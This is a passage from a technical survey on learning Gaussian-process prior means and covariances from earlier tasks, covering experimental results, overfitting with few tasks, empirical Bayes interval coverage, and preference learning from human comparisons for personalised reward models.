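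A second experiment used step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 at a random place. GPs with standard kernels fit such jumps badly. Fortuin and colleagues trained on 10,000 step functions and tested on 1,000. They compared a plain GP (zero mean, squared exponential kernel) with GPs that had a learned mean, a learned kernel or both. The likelihood in the table (higher is better) measures how much probability density a method gives to the held-out values, so it depends on the stated uncertainty as well as the prediction.

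| | Squared error, 1 point | Squared error, 5 points | Squared error, 20 points | Likelihood, 1 point | Likelihood, 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GP | 0.335 | 0.113 | 0.026 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Learned kernel | 0.323 | 0.093 | 0.024 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Learned mean | 0.196 | 0.095 | 0.027 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.186 | 0.078 | 0.022 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

With one data point, the learned mean cut the squared error by 41% and the learned kernel cut it by 4%. With five, the two did equally well, and with 20 the learned mean had no advantage over the plain GP.

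The learned mean was probably about 0.5 everywhere, because upward and downward steps average to 0.5 at every input if they are equally common. Before any data arrive, predicting 0.5 everywhere gives a squared error of 0.25, against 0.5 for predicting zero. So most of the gain probably came from knowing the right overall level, which a careful user could have set by hand. A single measurement from the new task could not have supplied that level, because its value is either 0 or 1.

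The likelihoods show the opposite pattern. The learned kernel raised the likelihood from 0.28 to 0.54, while the learned mean barely changed it. Learning the mean reduces the errors but leaves the uncertainty band as wide as before, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the prior mean. A learned mean with a standard kernel is enough for someone who needs only a best guess, but deciding whether that guess is reliable enough to act on also requires a kernel fitted to how much tasks vary around the mean.

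Learning both isn't always the best choice, though. Fortuin and colleagues also treated each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as a task. The function gives the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, and the GP has to fill in an image from a few known pixels. The training set has 60,000 images. With three known pixels, the squared errors were:

- 0.090 for the learned mean
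- 0.112 for the plain GP
- 0.151 for a learned mean and kernel together
- 0.166 for the learned kernel

Learning both the mean and the kernel gave the best likelihood but a worse error than the plain GP. The same was true with 300 pixels, where the error was 0.059 with both learned and 0.021 with only the mean learned.

With three known pixels, nearly all of the accuracy came from the learned mean. The neural network without a GP, which cannot respond to the known pixels, had an error of 0.097, and correcting the learned mean with three pixels only reduced the error to 0.090. When Fortuin and colleagues fitted the mean to the new image's three known pixels instead of to earlier images, the error rose to 0.200, the highest of all.

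The medical experiment included 4,000 earlier intensive-care patients and 4,000 new ones. The GP used each new patient's first 24 hours of data to predict the next 24.

| Squared error | Learned mean | Learned kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 13.98 | 82.93 | 9.15 |
| Urine output | 20,674 | 35,828 | 21,793 |
| Haematocrit | 19.63 | 837.31 | 19.76 |
| Creatinine | 1.92 | 1.58 | 0.91 |
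| Blood urea nitrogen | 441.5 | 1,058.4 | 412.1 |

The learned mean beat the learned kernel on every measure except creatinine, and learning both beat the learned kernel on all five. But some of these margins are due more to the poor fit of the zero mean than to the quality of the learned one. Haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, is typically between 30 and 45. The kernel-only GP's squared error of 837 corresponds to a typical error of 29 points, roughly what a prediction near zero would produce. Its predictions had probably drifted back towards the zero mean in the hours after the last measurement. Subtracting the average haematocrit of earlier patients would have prevented most of this error. The comparison includes neither this correction nor a plain GP, so it cannot show how much the shape of the learned mean added.

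### Finding a good input in a few tries

In Bayesian optimisation, a good prior mean can point to promising inputs before the first evaluation.

The 2018 robot experiments by Wang and colleagues used 1,800 past problems for one task, choosing a grasp, and 1,500 for another, choosing a grasp, a base position and a place to put the object. Plans scored higher for shorter motions and very low for impossible ones. With only 1% of the past data, the learned prior did poorly on both tasks. With more, up to 10%, it found better plans in five tries than either an ordinary GP search or another method that used past data.

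The gain can't all be attributed to the prior mean, because Wang and colleagues also estimated the covariance from past problems. The competing methods used a squared exponential kernel, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge suits grasps badly. On the harder problem, both competing methods did worse than random search. On artificial functions that suited that kernel, the learned prior with 100 past functions only matched ordinary GP search.

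HyperBO, the later method for tuning machine-learning systems, allows a cleaner comparison. Wang and colleagues tested a version with a neural-network mean against FSBO, an earlier method with a zero mean but the same type of kernel and training. One benchmark, HPO-B, has 86 test tasks across 16 kinds of tuning problem. On most of these tasks, the version with a learned mean was on average at least six times faster than FSBO, measured by the number of evaluations on the new task.

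The other benchmark, PD1, has 24 tasks, each a combination of a neural network, a data set and a batch size. For each test task, Wang and colleagues excluded past tasks that used the same data set, which left at most 18. HyperBO was on average at least three times faster than the best method outside its family. The learned mean had much lower errors than the other methods in the first few evaluations, but after 100 evaluations it was no longer ahead of FSBO. Of the 23 test tasks, the learned mean had a lower average error rate on 6 and FSBO on 10, and they tied to two decimal places on 7, though many of the differences were tiny.

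### Comparisons since 2025

The most extensive recent test is by Lin and colleagues, who predicted how a neural network's accuracy would change during training. Their benchmark has 35 data sets with 2,000 learning curves each. For each data set, they held out 1,000 curves for testing and drew the past tasks from the other 1,000. They cut 40% of the past curves short to imitate training runs stopped early.

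The learned prior was compared with a power-law fit, a transformer pretrained to extrapolate learning curves, and the simple rule that accuracy stays at its last observed value. With 10% of a curve observed, the learned prior had the lowest error on all 35 data sets. At 90%, the simple rule had a slightly better average rank, 1.54 against 1.57. On a score that also takes uncertainty into account, the simple rule was already ahead at 80%. Each doubling of the number of past curves improved the learned prior's results by a similar amount.

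Lin and colleagues also tested forecasting on 97 time-series data sets. Among 16 methods, the learned prior had an average rank of 7.6, compared with 10.9 and 12.4 for two GPs whose kernels they had fitted to the same past data. Four of the eight deep-learning models did better, the best with an average rank of 3.1. The past "tasks" were windows cut from the series, up to 100,000 per data set, so unlike patients, they were not independent. As in the robot experiments, the method learned both the mean and the covariance, so the results don't separate their contributions.

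A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the learned mean. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) uses a network trained on one function as the prior mean for another. The two functions share a slow wave, sin(x), but have different fast ripples. The learned mean lowered the test error at every sample size, most clearly with 20 points or fewer.

The first function is a better starting point than zero because it is closer to the second function, even though its ripples are wrong for the new task. From the formulas, the squared distance between the two functions, averaged over full cycles, is 0.21, while the second function's squared distance from zero is 0.565. If there were many earlier tasks with unrelated ripples, the ripples would average out and leave sin(x), at a squared distance of only 0.065. Averaging over many tasks would therefore give a better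 starting point than copying from one, though this is a calculation and not a result of the experiment.

*Towards Gaussian processes modelling to study the late effects of radiotherapy* (2025) applies MAGMA, the shared-mean method whose predictions account for uncertainty in the mean, to follow-up records of young people treated for brain tumours. The 95% intervals contained the true value for 94% of the missing measurements. This coverage is close to ideal, but it doesn't measure how much the shared mean improved the predictions.

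### What the successful cases have in common

Most of the large gains came with hundreds or thousands of past tasks. The main exception is tuning neural networks, where Wang and colleagues needed at least 18 past tasks to beat a prior that experts had tuned by hand. Even with 23 past tasks, every method that learned from them did worse than the hand-tuned prior when each task had only four evaluations. The version with a neural-network mean overtook the hand-tuned prior at about 200 evaluations per task. Reward models are fitted to a very different kind of data, but if the same holds for them, a few dozen people with a handful of judgements each would be too few to learn a useful average. Thousands of people might make up for having so few judgements from each.

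A few past tasks can be enough if they are very informative. In one artificial example, Wang and colleagues learned a prior from three functions with 200 points each, then predicted a fourth from three points. The prediction followed the new function's overall trend, whereas the uncertainty band of a GP fitted to the three points alone missed it. But Wang and colleagues had drawn all four functions from the same GP, so the tasks were related by design, as in the two-wave experiment, where both functions had the same slow wave.

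Most of the other experiments also guaranteed, or nearly guaranteed, that the new task would resemble the old ones. The test patients came from the same intensive-care data as the training patients, and the test curves came from the same data set as the past curves, so exchangeability was a reasonable assumption. It was a less safe assumption in HPO-B. For one kind of tuning problem, 2 of the 54 past functions were completely flat, and for another, 4 of 56 were, but none of the test functions were flat. On both kinds of problem, the methods that fitted the past tasks better tended to do worse on the new ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the flat functions caused this, although HyperBO still performed competitively.

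Finally, the outcomes were all numbers on a scale that meant the same thing in every task, such as pixel brightness, the length of a robot's path or an error rate. The outcome closest to a human judgement was the Glasgow Coma Scale, which clinicians score by checking a patient's responses against fixed criteria. People who rate an AI system's answers usually have much looser criteria, and one person may give a 4 out of 5 to an answer that another would give a 3.

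## What goes wrong when there are only a few tasks?

A prior mean learned from five patients depends heavily on which five happened to be in the hospital, so it can fit all five well and still be wrong about a sixth. The uncertainty band can also be wrong, because five patients are too few to reliably estimate how much patients differ.

### Overfitting to the earlier tasks

The marginal-likelihood loss penalises a flexible kernel but not a flexible mean. A flexible mean is most dangerous when the earlier tasks' inputs are scattered. If no two measurements across all the tasks share an input, a flexible enough mean network can pass through every measurement. The misfit term of the loss is then zero, and the rest of the loss falls without limit as the kernel's variance and the noise shrink towards zero. Minimising the loss therefore leads to a prior that reproduces the old measurements exactly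 and predicts, with complete certainty, that every new task will follow the same curve.

Fortuin and colleagues (2019) fitted the mean only on earlier tasks, so that it could not overfit the new task's data. But the prior can still overfit the set of earlier tasks, as Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues point out in *PACOH* (2021).

One experiment used two families of artificial functions to test a GP whose mean and kernel were both neural networks, fitted by marginal likelihood alone. The GP's error was clearly lower on the tasks used for fitting than on new tasks from the same family. The gap was pronounced with fewer than about 100 tasks and vanished as the number grew. Two methods that learn from earlier tasks without a GP showed similar gaps.

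This is unsurprising, because the network has far more weights than there are measurements to fit. The mean network in *PACOH* has four layers of 32 units, which comes to more than 3,000 weights for a function of one variable. The standard version of one of the two families has 20 tasks with five measurements each, or 100 measurements in all. Rothfuss and colleagues also suspect that the loss's penalty on flexible kernels is too weak for a neural-network kernel, although it may work well for a squared exponential kernel with two or three parameters.

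### A hyper-prior against overfitting

Their remedy is to put a normal hyper-prior, centred on zero, on the weights of both networks. This penalises large weights unless they improve the fit a lot, so the learned mean tends to be flatter and smoother.

The strength of this penalty comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which proves upper limits on a method's error on new data that hold with high probability. Let P be the hyper-prior, and let Q be the distribution over priors that the method settles on after seeing the earlier tasks. For N tasks with n measurements each, and with the settings that Rothfuss and colleagues use for GPs, the bound is

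expected loss on a new task ≤ −(1/Nn) Σ E[log Zᵢ] + (1/N + 1/(Nn)) KL(Q‖P) + C.

Here log Zᵢ is the log marginal likelihood of task i, averaged over priors drawn from Q. The first term measures how badly those priors fit the earlier tasks. The KL divergence measures how far Q has moved from the hyper-prior, and C does not depend on Q. With five tasks, the KL divergence has a weight of at least 0.2, however many measurements each task has. With 100 tasks, its weight can fall to about 0.01.

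The distribution Q that makes the bound smallest has a simple form. It is proportional to

P × exp(Σ log Zᵢ / (n + 1)).

Full Bayes uses the same formula without dividing by n + 1. The division makes a task with 200 measurements count about as much as a task with five, so adding tasks reduces the hyper-prior's influence, but adding measurements to existing tasks does not.

The bound is more useful for designing the penalty than as a guarantee. With these settings, C does not shrink to zero, so the bound stays above the true error even with unlimited data. Different settings remove this gap, but the penalty then shrinks more slowly. The proof also assumes that all tasks, old and new, are drawn independently from the same source. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) extends such bounds to methods that transfer something other than a prior.

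Rothfuss and colleagues apply the recipe by computing ten versions of the GP prior that together approximate Q. Each version produces a prediction for the new task, and the final prediction is an equal mixture of the ten. The mixture is wider where their predictions differ, so the final interval includes some of the uncertainty about the prior.

### Results with as few as five tasks

The smallest data set comes from SwissFEL, an X-ray laser in Switzerland whose operators adjust settings to maximise the energy of its pulses. Each task is one tuning session, in which the function to be learned gives pulse energy as a function of 12 settings. Five sessions with 200 measurements each served as earlier tasks, and four others as new ones. The table gives root-mean-square errors on new tasks for this and four other data sets.

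| Data | Earlier tasks | Plain GP | Learned prior, no hyper-prior | Learned prior with hyper-prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 5 | 0.876 | 0.974 | 0.376 |
| Artificial surfaces | 20 | 0.275 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Temperature sensors | 36 | 0.276 | 0.058 | 0.065 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 100 | 2.240 | 1.654 | 1.498 |
| Haematocrit | 100 | 2.768 | 2.634 | 2.361 |

With five laser sessions, the prior learned without a hyper-prior did no better than a plain GP, and perhaps slightly worse. Adding a hyper-prior cut the error by more than half. It made much less difference on the other data sets, and it made the results slightly worse on the temperature sensors.

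The results for uncertainty are more mixed. Rothfuss and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the events occurred. On the laser data, the gap was 0.135 for the plain GP, 0.096 for the learned prior without the hyper-prior and 0.038 with it. On the sensors and both medical measures, the learned prior without the hyper-prior predicted better than the plain GP but had a larger gap. On haematocrit, this was true even with the hyper-prior (a gap of 0.296, against 0.277 for the plain GP).

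Another experiment, on vaccine design, also used five tasks. Each task was a variant of an immune-system protein, and the function to be learned was how strongly each candidate peptide binds to that variant. For a sixth variant, the learned prior led to a nearly optimal choice among 813 peptides in fewer than ten tests and far outperformed standard priors. This is good evidence that five tasks can be enough. But the model was a Bayesian neural network instead of a GP, and it was tested on only one new task. The experiment also had no comparison without the hyper-prior, so how much the hyper-prior contributed is unknown.

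Tuning also requires tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues tuned each method's settings on a separate set of validation tasks. For the medical data, they had 100 patients for training and another 500 for validation. In the laser experiment, all nine sessions went to training or testing, so it is unclear what they used for tuning. Someone with only five tasks in total would have to choose the strength of the hyper-prior largely by judgement.

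### Errors in the estimated mean and covariance

Having only a few tasks causes trouble even for the simplest estimator, which uses no neural network and takes the sample mean and sample covariance of tasks measured at the same inputs.

The mean is the smaller problem. The estimated mean has error variance (k + σ²)/N at each input, so before the new task has any data, it beats a zero mean wherever the true mean is more than √((k + σ²)/N) from zero. With five tasks and no noise, that distance is only 0.45 between-task standard deviations.

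The covariance is harder to estimate. At each input the tasks' deviations from the average add up to zero, so N tasks can vary in at most N − 1 independent directions, and the sample covariance matrix has rank at most N − 1. Alice's prior came from only three other people, so its covariance has rank at most two. Once she has rated 19 °C and 21 °C, the posterior variance at 27 °C is exactly zero, which leaves no uncertainty about her opinion of a hot room.

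The problem starts well before the variance reaches zero. Predicting a new input from t measurements amounts to estimating t regression coefficients from N earlier tasks, and a regression with many coefficients and few cases fits too closely. Wang and colleagues show that in their 2018 method the posterior variance comes out too small on average, and that multiplying it by

(N − 1)/(N − t − 1)

removes the bias. With 20 earlier tasks and ten measurements of the new one, the factor is 19/9, or 2.11, which makes intervals about 45% wider.

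This correction repairs the stated variance but not the prediction, which uses the same badly estimated coefficients. From the formulas in Wang and colleagues' proof, the estimated prior adds an average squared error of

(N − 2 + t)/(N(N − t − 2))

times the correct posterior variance of a measurement. With 20 earlier tasks this is 5% before the new task has any data, 17.5% after ten measurements and 175% after 17. Unlike a bad prior mean, a badly estimated covariance can matter more as the new task's data accumulate, relative to the uncertainty that remains.

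Wang and colleagues therefore require N ≥ T + 2, where N is the number of earlier tasks and T is the number of evaluations planned for the new task. The last prediction comes after t = T − 1 evaluations, so this condition keeps N − t − 2 positive. Their guarantee for the search as a whole needs more earlier tasks, with N ≥ T + 22 at 95% confidence.

All of this applies to a covariance estimated entry by entry. A squared exponential kernel has only a few parameters, so it can give a usable covariance from a few tasks if its shape roughly suits them.

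### When the estimated between-task variance is zero

Even a single between-task variance, τ², is hard to estimate from a few tasks. In the one-number model, the tasks' estimates vary partly because the true values differ and partly because of sampling error, which has variance V. Their sample variance is therefore τ² + V on average. The usual estimate of τ² is the sample variance minus V, or zero if that is negative.

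With five tasks and τ² equal to V, the usual estimate of τ² is zero 26% of the time. Maximum likelihood, which divides by N instead of N − 1, gives zero 36% of the time. With 20 tasks, the usual estimate is zero only about 4% of the time. But the risk also depends on how noisy the tasks are. If the true weight on a baseball player's own average were .21, as Efron estimated, the estimate from a sample of 18 players would be zero 29% of the time.

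A zero estimate turns partial pooling into complete pooling. The weight ω on each task's own data and the stated variance ωV both become zero. Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, warn that an unwary analyst would then report, with almost unlimited confidence, that every task equals the shared mean. They add that such cases occur in every field. A personalised reward model fitted in the same way would presumably give everyone the same rewards, most often when each person has supplied few judgements, because V is then large. This is an inference from the formula for measured values.

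Positive estimates of τ² also tend to cause too much shrinkage. The weight on the shared mean is V/(V + τ²), and underestimating τ² raises this weight by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. When all tasks have the same V, the estimated weight averages (N − 1)/(N − 3) times the true weight, before any capping at 1. This is twice the true weight with five tasks and 12% above it with 20. The James–Stein rule removes this bias by using N − 3 in place of N − 1.

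Morris and Tang propose a different correction, which is to maximise the likelihood multiplied by τ². This product is zero at τ² = 0, so the estimate can never be zero. One of their examples has ten tasks with V = 1, a known mean of zero, and squared deviations that add up to 8. Maximum likelihood gives τ² = 0, while the adjusted version gives 0.64, which puts a weight of 0.39 on each task's own data. Full Bayes with a flat hyper-prior on τ² gives nearly the same weight, 0.34.

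### Intervals that are too narrow

Suppose that each of N earlier tasks has so much data that its true value is known exactly, and that these values follow a normal distribution. An analyst computes their average and standard deviation s and treats both as correct. Before the new task has any data, the analyst predicts that its true value will lie within 1.96s of the average, which is a nominal 95% interval.

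With N = 5 tasks, a nominal 95% interval of the tasks' average ± 1.96s, where s is their sample standard deviation, contains a new task's value only about 85% of the time. The average is uncertain, which widens the correct interval by a factor of √(1 + 1/N), or 1.095. The standard deviation is also uncertain, so the correct interval uses 2.776 instead of 1.96, the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Multiplying 2.776s by 1.095 gives the correct half-width, 3.04s.

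| Earlier tasks | Actual coverage of the nominal 95% interval | Half-width needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 4.97s |
| 5 | 85% | 3.04s |
| 20 | 93% | 2.14s |
| 100 | 94.6% | 1.99s |

Most of the loss in coverage comes from having to estimate the variance. With five tasks, coverage is 85%. It would be 93% if the analyst knew the variance and had to estimate only the mean. Allowing only for uncertainty in the mean, as MAGMA does, would raise coverage to only 88%.

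These percentages are averages over many possible sets of earlier tasks, and coverage can be much lower for a particular set. About 9% of the time, five tasks lie so close together that s is less than half the true standard deviation. The interval then covers at most 67% of new tasks. A hospital with such a set would give every new patient an interval that is too narrow until it re-estimated the prior.

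Noise within the tasks can make these problems worse. Morris and Tang report that nominal 95% intervals based on maximum likelihood may cover the true value only 50% to 80% of the time, even when the estimate of τ² is above zero.

Adding tasks does not fix every coverage failure. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) shows that even a correct prior guarantees coverage only on average across tasks. When τ² and V are equal, coverage is 99% for a task at the population mean, 78% for a task two between-task standard deviations away, and 41% for a task three away. Coverage is therefore worst for unusual tasks, which may be the ones that matter most.

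### Which remedies work

Full Bayes accounts for uncertainty in the mean and the variance together. With the standard vague hyper-prior, whose density for the variance is proportional to 1/τ², it gives exactly the correct half-widths in the table. With few tasks, though, the result depends heavily on the hyper-prior. A flat hyper-prior on τ² seems just as neutral, but with five tasks it gives a half-width of 6.67s instead of 3.04s. With 20 tasks the flat hyper-prior gives 2.29s and the standard one gives 2.14s, and with 100 tasks they almost agree.

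Morris and Tang build their method on the flat hyper-prior because it tends to make intervals too wide rather than too narrow. In the cases they checked, their intervals reached or exceeded the nominal coverage with as few as four tasks when the shared mean was one unknown number. In the five-task example, the flat hyper-prior's 95% interval is wider than it needs to be and covers the new task 99.6% of the time.

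Other corrections keep the empirical Bayes estimate and widen the interval around it. Morris's approach adds a term to a task's variance:

ωV + v(d − μ)²,

where d is the task's own estimate, μ is the shared mean and v is the variance of the shrinkage weight. The extra term is largest for tasks far from the mean, since a wrong weight would move them the most. In the example with ten tasks, exact calculation under the flat hyper-prior gives v = 0.045. For a task two units from the mean, the variance rises from 0.34 to 0.52. Hoff also describes an older proposal by Laird and Louis, which uses the bootstrap, a way of measuring uncertainty by repeating the estimation on resampled or simulated data.

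These methods are still designed to give the right coverage on average over tasks. When individual tasks matter, Hoff recommends an interval that keeps exactly 95% coverage for every task, whatever the prior. It uses the other tasks only to shorten the interval where the new task's value is likely to lie, so a prior badly estimated from a few tasks makes the interval wider but doesn't change its coverage. In a survey of household radon in 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were narrower than ordinary ones in 77 counties, and the ordinary ones were 30% wider on average. The method requires normally distributed data and at least two measurements from each task, and Hoff presents it for single numbers, not for whole functions.

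*Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (2024) fits the mean and kernel of a GP prior under constraints intended to make the resulting intervals trustworthy. With only a few tasks, nobody can check whether such constraints have worked. If the intervals contain the true value in all of five new tasks, their real coverage could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that coverage exceeds 95% would take 59 new tasks without a miss.

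The easiest remedy is a simpler mean function. Estimating one more feature of the average function, such as a slope, reduces the error if the square of its true size exceeds its between-task variance (plus noise) divided by the number of tasks, N. Otherwise, leaving it at zero is more accurate. Alice's three predecessors gave average ratings of 6, 7 and 2 at the three temperatures, which differ from the overall average of 5 by 1, 2 and −3. The mean square of these differences is 4.67. The three people's curves vary around the average curve with a variance of about 0.89 per temperature, and a third of this is 0.30. So data from even three people is enough to learn that 27 °C is too hot, but it might not be enough to learn a small dip between 20 °C and 21 °C.

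With five tasks, a constant mean is therefore a sensible default, and a large network is hard to justify without a strong hyper-prior. A constant can also provide much of the benefit, as it probably did in Fortuin and colleagues' step-function experiment.

### Why more data per task cannot replace more tasks

The coverage example already assumes unlimited data within each task, and five tasks still give only 85% coverage. More measurements per task reduce the noise in each task's estimated value but do not add more values. Even without noise, the standard error of the estimated between-task variance with N tasks is √(2/(N − 1)) times the variance itself, which is 71% with five tasks, 32% with 20 and 14% with 100.

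A similar result exists for reward models. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, study a model trained on N raters who each judge n pairs of answers. They bound the gap between the model's average loss on these data and its average loss over the whole population of users. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1/3N) [g + √(g² + 18gN(a/n + b))], where g = ln(2/δ).

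The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here a is the variance of the loss within one rater's judgements, averaged over raters, and b is the variance of the raters' average losses. More judgements per rater shrink a/n but do not change b, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero.

With invented values of a = 0.04 and b = 0.01, and δ at 5%, a budget of 5,000 judgements gives the following bounds:

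- 0.52 for five raters with 1,000 judgements each, which is nearly useless for a loss between 0 and 1
- 0.017 for 500 raters with ten judgements each
- 0.009 for 5,000 raters with one judgement each

Barreto and colleagues find that one judgement per rater is the best use of a fixed budget, if recruiting that many people is feasible. Their bound applies to the loss of a given model, but not to the accuracy of a prior. A prior also has to describe how much people differ, and a developer with only one judgement from each person cannot separate disagreement from noise. In their experiments, the personalised model did become more accurate on 500 new users as the number of simulated raters increased.

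If the GP results carry over to reward models, they also apply to the earlier example, in which 600 people compare answers in three domains. The small-sample errors in the coverage table are negligible for a sample of 600 people, but with only three domains, the nominal 95% interval covers a new domain only 77% of the time. Adding a fourth and fifth domain would change that figure, but doubling the comparisons in each domain would not.

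## What changes when the data are human comparisons instead of measured values?

A person who compares two answers tells us which one has the higher reward, but not by how much, and sometimes picks the worse one by mistake. The two-level model can handle such data if we change only the likelihood, which links the reward function to the data, so that it gives the probability of a choice instead of the density of a measured value. Each person's reward function is still a draw from a GP with a shared mean.

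Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, worked this out for one person and a zero prior mean. They use the probit, so the probability of preferring A is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the person's error in perceiving each reward. The Bradley–Terry model has the logistic function in place of Φ, and the examples below use that version.

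### How choices update the prior mean

With measured values, the posterior is exactly normal because both the prior and the noise are normal. Multiplying a normal density by a series of logistic or probit curves gives a lopsided distribution, so the earlier posterior formula no longer holds. But the peak of this distribution, which is the most probable set of rewards r̂, has a similar form. Under the Bradley–Terry model it is

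r̂ = m + Kβ,

where m and K are the prior means and covariances of the compared answers. For each answer, β is the number of times the person chose it minus the number of times that r̂ predicts. This surplus of wins takes the place of the gap between the measurements and the prior mean. Since β depends on r̂, a computer has to solve the equation by repeated adjustment. Chu and Ghahramani derive the zero-mean probit version and prove that the search is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a false peak.

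Suppose earlier people's rewards for answer A were higher than their rewards for answer B by 1 on average, and this gap had a between-person variance of 1. If a new person's gap were certain to be 1, the probability of their choosing A would be 73%. Averaging over the possible gaps gives about 70%, because a gap above 1 raises the probability by less than a gap equally far below 1 lowers it.

Now the person compares A and B three times and chooses B every time. The most probable gap falls to −0.29, which means a 43% chance of choosing A. This gap satisfies the equation because the predicted number of wins for A is 3 × 0.43 = 1.29 and the actual number is zero, which gives 1 + 1 × (0 − 1.29) = −0.29. The prior mean still matters a good deal after three unanimous choices, since a prior mean of zero would give a gap of −0.88, or a 29% chance of choosing A.

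The peak alone carries no measure of uncertainty, which an analyst needs for averaging over possible gaps and for learning a shared prior by EM. The common approximations replace the lopsided posterior with a normal distribution:

- Laplace's method centres the normal distribution on the peak and sets its variance from how sharply the posterior curves there.
- Expectation propagation takes the comparisons one at a time. It replaces each comparison's logistic or probit curve with a normal one, chosen so that the posterior's mean and variance come out as they would with the true curve. It repeats this until the normal curves settle.
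- Variational methods search for the normal distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior.

In the example, Laplace's method gives the gap a mean of −0.29 and a variance of 0.58, close to the −0.30 and 0.61 from numerical integration. The approximation is much worse when the prior is vague. With a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 25, the posterior after three choices of A peaks at 3.1, which Laplace's method uses as the mean, but the actual mean is 4.8. This happens because the choices make large negative gaps very unlikely but hardly constrain large positive ones. A prior learned from other people will usually be narrower, so the error should be smaller for pooled models than for models fitted to one person's choices.

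With a probit likelihood, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process. Benavoli and Azzimonti make predictions by sampling from it directly instead of using a normal approximation. The logistic likelihood has no such formula for the exact posterior.

A single comparison also has limited influence, whereas a surprising measurement can move an estimate by any amount. One comparison changes an answer's surplus of wins by less than 1, so it moves the most probable gap by less than the gap's prior variance. Near the most probable gap, a comparison with predicted probability p gives about as much information as a direct measurement of the gap with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)). That variance is lowest, at 4, when p is 50%, and it is 21 when p is 95%. With a between-person variance of 1, the weight on a person's own choices is therefore at most about 20% after one comparison of a pair, 50% after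 four and 80% after sixteen.

Because p depends on the prior mean, the posterior variance does too, whereas with measured values it does not. In the example, Laplace's method gives a variance of 0.58 from a prior mean of 1 and 0.62 from a prior mean of zero. The difference is small here, but a prior mean that wrongly predicts near-certain choices would have a larger effect.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

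Choices depend only on differences in reward, so comparisons don't determine the overall level of the shared mean. The problem is worse when people only compare answers to the same question, as is common with language models, because adding a different constant to the rewards for each question then changes no predicted choice. A shared mean learned from such data can rank the answers to a medical question, but only the prior determines whether the best of them gets a higher reward than the best answer to a coding question.

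Comparisons also confound the scale of the rewards with the noise in people's choices. In the probit formula, doubling both the rewards and σ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so modellers have to fix one of them. For example, *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) fixes σ² at 0.5 and estimates the scale of the reward function. The Bradley–Terry model also has a fixed amount of noise. If the model assumes the same noise for everyone, a careful person will appear to have stronger preferences than a careless one.

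Differences in how noisy people's choices are can distort the average of their preferences. Suppose one person prefers A to B by one unit and another prefers B to A by one unit, but the first person's noise is half the standard amount and the second's is twice the standard amount. A Bradley–Terry model gives them gaps of 2 and −0.5. The average is 0.75, which corresponds to a 68% probability of choosing A, even though the two preferences cancel out. More comparisons would not correct this, because equally noisy people with preferences of different strengths would make the same choices.

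*Preference Identification* (2018), an economics paper, gives conditions under which an experimenter can learn a person's preferences to any desired precision from finitely many choices between pairs. It also shows that the utility function behind those preferences is harder to identify.

Comparisons can reveal only the pattern of differences in a shared mean: which answers people prefer on average, and how large one average gap is relative to another. They can do this only if chains of comparisons connect the answers or a kernel relates them. The pattern is enough to rank outputs and predict choices, but predicting a score out of 5 also requires some scores.

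Learning how much people vary around the mean requires several choices from each person. If 70% of people choose A, the average gap could be 1 with a variance of 1, or everyone could have the same gap of 0.83. Asking each person twice would help distinguish these cases, because 64% of people would give the same answer both times if their gaps varied, compared with 58% if they did not. The difference is small, so a developer would need many people to detect it from one pair.

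An even split is also ambiguous. Half the people may strongly prefer A and the other half B, or everyone may be indifferent and pick at random because they have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no estimator can tell such cases apart using only anonymous forced choices. Letting people abstain would show how many have no preference.

### A shared prior learned from listeners

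The closest precedent for learning a GP prior mean from human comparisons is a study of hearing aids. Tuning a hearing aid to someone's taste takes many slow, tiring listening tests. Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes (2009), in *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization*, asked whether other people's choices could reduce the number of tests. They separately analysed data from 14 listeners with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing. Each listener had made 576 comparisons, choosing the better of two sounds processed with different hearing-aid settings. Groot, Heskes and colleagues (2011), whose listener groups were the same sizes as in the 2009 study, used sentences distorted by noise or by one of two kinds of clipping, with eight levels of each.

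Birlutiu and colleagues write a listener's reward function as a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each sound:

r(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The weights α describe one listener's taste, and all listeners' weights come from a shared normal distribution with mean μ and covariance S. EM estimates this distribution much as it does for ratings. The E-step now uses Laplace's method or expectation propagation to approximate the posterior of listener j's weights by a normal distribution with mean aⱼ and covariance Pⱼ. The M-step sets μ to the average of the aⱼ over the N listeners, and S to

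(I + Σ Pⱼ + Σ (aⱼ − μ)(aⱼ − μ)ᵀ) / (N + 1).

The identity matrix I comes from a hyper-prior and counts as one invented listener. *Multi-Task Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a conference version by Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, also includes a hyper-prior on the mean, which pulls μ towards zero.

Birlutiu and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one listener at a time and learning the prior from the other 13 or 17. They then fitted the left-out listener's reward function to a growing number of that person's comparisons, once with the learned prior and once with a flat prior. Where the two models' predictions differed, the model with the learned prior was right significantly more often, especially after few comparisons.

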